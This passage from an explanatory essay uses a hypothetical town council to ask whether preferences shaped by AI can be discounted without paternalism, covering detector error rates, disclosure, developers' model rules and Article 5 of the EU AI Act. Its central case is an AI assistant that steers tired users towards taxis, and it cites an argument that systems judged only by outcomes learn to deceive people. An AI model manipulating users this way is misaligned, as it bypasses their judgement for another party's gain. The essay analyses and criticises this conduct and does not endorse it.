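Suppose that 100 people become more lenient about the manager after talking to a chatbot. The researchers show 50 of them the chatbot's instructions and the transcript, then ask all 100 to judge the manager again. If 20 of the informed people and 12 of the uninformed people return to their original view, about 12 of the informed people would probably have done so anyway. The information therefore accounts for only about 8 of the 20, so it would be a mistake to conclude that all 20 had been manipulated.

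Some of those 8 might be reacting to the discovery that the chatbot had a hidden aim, and on reflection might still accept what it said about the manager. The researchers could look into this by asking for their reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend. The 30 who kept their new view might not all be like Cara, either. Some might be like Beth, and approve of the change as a result of the change itself. An experiment like this can test whether people would disown an influence once they know about it, which is what Colburn's account and Christman's later account require, but it can't settle whether that is the right test.

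The council might use the same method when it shows Dev the record of what his assistant suggested. If he then changes his answer, the record may have changed his mind, or he may have answered differently for no particular reason. The council could ask other residents the same question twice without telling them anything new, and count how many change their answers. This would show how often people in the town waver about the bus, though not whether Dev was wavering.

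## Can AI-shaped preferences be filtered out without paternalism?

So far the council has worked from forms that residents fill in. Suppose it now buys a program that estimates what everyone in town wants, including people who never reply. The program reads letters to the council and travel records that residents have agreed to share, and predicts how each person would rate a statement such as "The town should bring back the evening bus". *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes real systems that work similarly. On platforms such as Polis, participants write statements and vote on one another's, and the software looks for statements that appeal to people with little else in common. In some newer systems, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) writes the statements itself and predicts how each participant would rate them.

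The council's program estimates that most residents want the bus line to stay closed. A councillor then points out that the AI assistant Dev uses has been steering people towards taxis for a year. Dev took eleven taxis last month, so the program recorded him as firmly against the bus, treating the result of the steering as evidence of what he wants. The councillor proposes to discount every preference that AI produced and add up the rest. Residents would keep their votes in elections, but the council will decide about the bus largely from these estimates, so anyone whose preference it discounts loses some say.

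### Four filters and five residents

The council needs a rule for picking out the preferences to discount. The accounts of authenticity and the formal models suggest four:

- Endorsement after disclosure: the council tells a resident how her preference came about, and discounts it if she then disowns it.
- Covert influence: the council discounts a preference if some influence explains it only as long as the resident is unaware of that influence.
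- Non-resistance to the history: the council discounts a preference if the resident would have resisted its development had she paid attention at the time.
- Difference from a no-AI baseline: the council discounts a preference if the resident would not have had it without AI.

To get definite verdicts, suppose Ana says the buses were dreadful but called them reliable in a survey before the closure. Suppose also that Dev's assistant succeeded mainly by suggesting taxis when he was tired, and that when he sees the record, he says he likes taxis anyway.

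| Resident | Endorsement after disclosure | Covert influence | Non-resistance to the history | Difference from a no-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Keep: she still prefers her evenings at home | Discount: her reason does not survive the old survey | Unclear: she might have been relieved or furious | Keep: AI played no part |
| Ben | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Eva | Keep | Keep | Unclear: she was about five at the time | Keep: AI played no part |
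| Cara | Keep | Keep | Keep | Discount: without the chatbot she would have said yes |
| Dev | Keep: he still likes taxis | Discount: the timing worked only while he was unaware of it | Discount: he would have switched the assistant off | Discount: without the assistant he would have said yes |

Ben is the only person for whom every filter gives the same result. The results differ for Ana because her reason changes when she sees her old survey answer. She can no longer say that she dislikes the bus because it was unreliable, so she says that she has come to like staying in. Endorsement after disclosure accepts the new reason, while the covert-influence filter depends on what explained her preference before she saw the answer. A council that used the covert-influence filter would have to decide whether Ana could send in the same "no" the next day with her new reason. If she could, the filter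 would have the same effect as endorsement after disclosure. If she couldn't, the council would be holding a past mistake against her.

Endorsement after disclosure keeps all five answers. In a larger town, some people would disown theirs, as happened in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with books. But those residents would be withdrawing their own answers, whereas with the other three filters somebody else decides which answers to discard.

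### AI as the criterion

The baseline filter is closest to what the councillor asked for, but it discounts Cara's change of mind, which almost nobody would want. If her neighbour had found the same accurate figures in a library leaflet and changed her mind for the same reason, the filter would keep the neighbour's "no" but not Cara's. It would also keep the preference of a resident whom a human taxi driver talked out of the bus by waiting at the station for tired commuters. And if residents who like to check the facts mostly do so with a chatbot, the filter will disproportionately discount the preferences of the people who took the most trouble over the question.

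The council could combine two of the filters and discount a preference only if AI produced it through covert influence. Of the five residents, this rule excludes only Dev, which is probably the result the councillor had in mind. But if covert influence spoils Dev's answer, it ought to spoil Ana's too, so the council needs a reason for keeping hers. The reason can't be that somebody profited from Dev's change of mind, because the council profited from Ana's.

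Scale is a better reason. One firm's assistant can steer thousands of residents in the same direction, which no taxi driver at a station could do. That is a serious worry about the firm's power over the town, but Dev's preference is no less his own than it would be if he were the firm's only customer.

### What the council would have to know

Even the combined rule requires information that is hard to get, partly because AI may have shaped the standpoint from which a resident judges the disclosure. Leuenberger's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* discusses apps that offer friendship or romance on demand. People form their picture of themselves partly from how others respond to them, and a companion app tends to agree with its user and knows only what the user tells it. Leuenberger therefore thinks such apps are badly placed to correct self-deception and may encourage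 it.

Suppose Dev's assistant also chats with him in the evenings, and over the year he has come to see himself as a busy man whose time is worth more than a taxi fare. If the council shows him the record of taxi suggestions, he will judge it by that view of himself and see nothing wrong, much as Beth would thank the dean. The council could add the evening chats to the record, but he would judge those by the same view.

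AI can influence a person's standpoint without spoiling it. Leuenberger also thinks that talking to an AI companion can prompt people to reflect, help them notice inconsistencies, and let them try out ways of being that they would hide from others. She bases her argument on how the apps are designed rather than on measurements of changed self-images, and expects the effects to differ from person to person.

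Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what Dev would have wanted without his assistant, so the council would have to compare groups. Suppose that 60 out of 100 residents who use the assistant say no to the bus, compared with 45 out of 100 who don't use it. The assistant may have caused the difference, or its users may be richer or live nearer the station. Even if the assistant caused the whole difference and turned nobody towards the bus, only 15 of the 60 "no" answers are due to it. The other 45 people would have said no anyway, and the comparison doesn't show who they are. The assistant also influences residents who don't use it, through friends who do.

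The town also has no pure opinion that the council could find by removing the AI's influence. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure for finding it. Polls, elections and AI summaries each produce a reasonable but fallible representation, and each depends on choices about whom to ask and what to ask them.

The last difficulty is that the council can rarely tell from the data where a preference came from. It could search for letters that read as if a chatbot wrote them, but a resident who speaks little English may use a chatbot to write a good letter expressing a view she has held for twenty years. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, count this kind of help with translating and expressing views among the main things AI could do for public debate. The search would flag her letter and miss Dev, who ticked the box himself. Only the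 taxi firm has a good record of how the assistant influenced him.

### Ninety of the 170

Suppose somebody nevertheless builds a fairly good detector. The assistant has steered 100 of 1,000 residents, and the detector flags 80 of those 100. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 900, which is 90 people. So 90 of the 170 flagged residents were not steered. If the council tells a flagged resident that his preference isn't really his own, it will be wrong more often than right.

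The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how common steering is. The table shows how that share changes for the same detector when the assistant has steered fewer or more people.

| Residents steered, out of 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 86% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 11% |

So the flags are reliable only when the assistant has steered about half the town, and the council would then be discounting 450 steered residents. With 100 steered residents, the detector would have to wrongly flag about 1 per cent of the others, instead of 10, for nine out of ten flags to be right.

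The wrong flags may not cancel out, because they may fall mostly on one side. The assistant steers people towards "no", so a detector trained on examples of steered residents will probably learn to treat a "no" as suspicious. Suppose that 430 of the 900 unsteered residents want the bus and 470 don't. The 100 steered residents also say no, so the count is 430 to 570. If all 90 wrong flags fall on people who say no, the council discounts 170 "no" answers and is left with 430 to 400 in favour of the bus, which overturns the majority among the unsteered residents.

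A perfect detector would not solve the problem either, because removing a steered answer does not restore the answer the person would have given. Suppose that 445 of the 900 want the bus and 455 don't, and that 60 of the other 100 would have wanted it without the assistant. The town would have favoured the bus by 505 to 495, but the assistant led all 100 to answer "no". If the council identifies exactly those 100 people and discounts their answers, the count is 445 to 455 and the line stays closed. The firm still gets the result it wanted, and the 100 residents also lose their say.

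The detector would be more useful for deciding whom to talk to. If the council asks the 170 flagged residents again, 80 of the 100 steered residents can reconsider their answers, and the 90 flagged by mistake lose ten minutes each.

### For Dev's good or for everyone else's

Whether a filter is paternalistic depends largely on why the council uses it. Suppose the council discounts Dev's "no" because it believes he would be happier and richer taking the bus. It is then replacing his judgement of his own good with its own, which fits Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism as closely as discounting a preference in a calculation can. This paternalism would be especially awkward, because the council would be bypassing Dev's judgement while objecting that someone had already bypassed it.

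The council might instead be thinking of the nurses and of Eva's niece. A taxi firm that steers 100 residents has in effect added up to 100 voices to its own, so everyone else's voice counts for less. Discounting the steered answers isn't paternalistic, because the aim is to protect other people from the firm. Throwing out forged forms isn't paternalistic for the same reason.

But discounting Dev's answer differs from discarding a forged form, because Dev endorses his answer. When the council discounts it to remove the firm's influence, it also takes away his say, along with that of any steered residents who would have said no anyway. Dev loses the same amount of say whether the council acts for his sake or for the nurses' sake. If it acts for the nurses, the charge of paternalism no longer applies, but the objection from equal standing still does.

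The council may also simply want an accurate estimate of how much people would use a bus, without any view about what is good for them. Discounting weak evidence for that purpose is no more paternalistic than ignoring a broken thermometer. But it justifies only a cautious estimate for the town as a whole, perhaps with a range that allows for the assistant having caused 15 of every 60 "no" answers.

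Discounting would also give the firm a new way to influence the result. If the council discards the answers of people whom an assistant has steered, the firm need not persuade anyone who wants the bus. It could run a clumsy campaign among them and make sure the council found out, and the council would then discard their answers.

The council might defend the filter by pointing out that it needs some rule for adding up preferences, and that counting them all as they stand is also a rule. Cass Sunstein similarly defends nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice that affect what people do without removing any option, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. He says that every choice comes in some frame, so objecting to framing in general is pointless. Koralus (2025) replies in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* that this ignores the difference between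 acting and leaving something alone. He thinks any government that isn't totalitarian has to observe that difference, since there are many things a liberal government may not interfere with.

If Koralus is right, failing to undo the firm's influence on Dev is not equivalent to discounting Dev. The reply is weaker for a council that helped shape the residents' preferences by closing the line, and it does not justify leaving the firm alone.

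### Telling people and asking again

If the council tells Dev what his assistant did and asks him again, he keeps his say whatever his answer. But the council also has to decide what to do when people don't reply. Koralus discusses the same choice for pensions, where an employer can enrol people unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or refuse to let them proceed until they decide. Suppose the council writes to the 170 flagged residents and 60 never reply. If it discounts everyone who fails to confirm, it silences 60 people, probably more than half of whom nobody steered. If it keeps every answer that nobody withdraws, it silences no one, but some steered answers will survive because people didn't open the letter. The second rule is better, because residents who have already answered shouldn't have to answer again to count.

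Wording matters as well. Psychologists have found that people tend to answer differently when asked which option they reject rather than which they accept. Koralus points out that such effects are harder to find than popular books suggest, and that some researchers see no evidence that nudges work once they correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Still, a letter that begins "You may have been manipulated" is itself an attempt to change someone's answer. The council could send half the residents a plainer version and compare the replies.

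Disclosure is an incomplete safeguard. Enríquez and colleagues observe that a manipulative system could be completely open about its methods and still damage people's deliberations. For example, an assistant might announce that it promotes taxis, then promote them at midnight to someone too tired to care. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that disclosure might also put people off good arguments.

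Koralus argues that AI is better used to ask people questions than to nudge them. He fears that AI nudging at a very large scale would become "a kind of soft totalitarianism", because it would guide everyone towards what the designers think best and keep people from learning by trying things for themselves. He proposes assistants that work more like Socrates, keeping a problem manageable while the user reaches his own judgement. Such an assistant might ask Dev how he got home before last year, what he spends on taxis now, and whether he would miss them. This would respect him more than a letter telling him what had gone wrong with his preferences. But questions can steer too. Asking Dev how often the bus left him standing in the rain, for example, would push him towards taxis. Koralus offers a design principle, so somebody would still have to check which questions an assistant asks.

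Residents could also talk to each other. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help thousands of people do this at once by prompting them to reflect, summarising what they write and keeping the discussion civil, while people reach the conclusions. They think language models should be kept at a distance from formal decisions. Revel and Pénigaud agree that AI summaries of opinion should inform a decision and never settle it, and they warn that politicians could use such summaries to justify decisions they had already made. The council would also have to check what the summary left out. Enríquez and colleagues note that language models tend to under-represent minority views, and Eva's street might be a minority of ten households.

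The six-month trial that would help with Eva's answer would also let Dev find out whether he prefers taxis to a real bus.

### The makers' own rules

All these remedies leave the assistant free to keep steering people. The alternative is to restrict what it may do, which requires no judgement about any resident's preference.

Some developers publish rules of this kind for their models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something has gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude may limit what the model does, but may not have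 it manipulate users against their interests. Anthropic also applies a version of the endorsement test to dependence on the model, which is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. This would cover an assistant that told Dev only true facts that favoured taxis, a case that is hard to count as covert influence in Colburn's sense.

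Anthropic's rule about disclosure resembles Colburn's test, but has the advantage that the model applies it before influencing anyone. The rule about reflection has a familiar weakness, since a person may approve of a dependence because they are already dependent. Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and the models may not behave that way. The companies can also revise the documents at any time, and neither document binds other companies, such as a taxi firm that trains its own assistant.

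### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the law would bind the firm. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, and a system breaks the law only if it meets all of them:

1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
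2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must do so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

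According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones. The techniques in the original proposal were close to the hidden adverts in Colburn's cinema. The final version doesn't require the influence to be secret, since it also covers people who notice it but can't resist it.

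The third condition asks whether people would have decided otherwise, so it contains a baseline. But it does not apply to Cara, because accurate figures did not impair her ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission treats transparent persuasion with relevant and accurate information as lawful. Authorities normally ask whether a technique is likely to impair the judgement of an average person in the group it targets. They look at particular individuals where that is hard to judge, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. Since they don't have to examine users one at a time, a single investigation of the assistant could protect all 100 steered residents without flagging any of them.

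Dev's assistant comes close to meeting the second condition. The European Commission says that manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or situational factors, and tiredness is a situational factor. One of its examples is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Nobody at the firm intended to manipulate Dev, but the ban can still apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques by itself, unless the behaviour is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. So the question of who meant to manipulate Dev, which was decisive on Noggle's account, matters much less here.

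The ban would probably not cover the assistant, because the fourth condition requires significant harm, meaning a significant adverse effect on someone's health, safety or finances. The European Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. A few extra taxi fares, from a habit that Dev could drop within a week, would hardly qualify. Harm to other people also counts, so a complainant could point to nurses who have no way home because the line stayed closed. But she would have to show a plausible causal link from late-night suggestions, through a consultation, to the council's decision. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

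Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like 5(1)(a), it requires material distortion and significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Tiredness isn't on the list, and the European Commission says that loneliness doesn't count as a social or economic situation, though a system that exploits it may fall under 5(1)(a). If the assistant picked out residents who were deep in debt and steered them into taking taxis on expensive credit, the firm would face a much greater legal risk.

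Because the ban requires harm, it also allows some manipulation for a person's own good. The European Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer its users towards giving up smoking. The ban doesn't cover this chatbot because temporary discomfort is not significant harm and the health benefits outweigh it. If the users had asked for subliminal help, this would be character planning with a hired expert. The Commission includes consent in a separate example about learning a language, but not in this one.

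Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would object to a chatbot that deceived the smokers. They argue that a system judged only by outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, because overstating a treatment's chances makes patients stick to it. They regard this as the mirror image of flattery, in which a system deceives people to win their approval. They would therefore make honesty a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. They do allow an assistant to choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest doctor does, which leaves open how much emphasis on taxis is too much.

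Consumer law may suit Dev better than the AI Act. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm. A practice need only be likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that he would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The directive covers the taxi rides but not Dev's opinion about the bus, which isn't a purchase.

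The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but according to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the rules on prohibited practices only on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission had already used other digital laws to examine the risks of generative AI, and that it opened a formal investigation in January 2026. The Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret "significant harm".

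Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act may complain to the national authority, even if the system didn't influence them. So a nurse who needs the bus can ask the authority to investigate Dev's AI assistant, while Dev goes on liking taxis and telling the council so.
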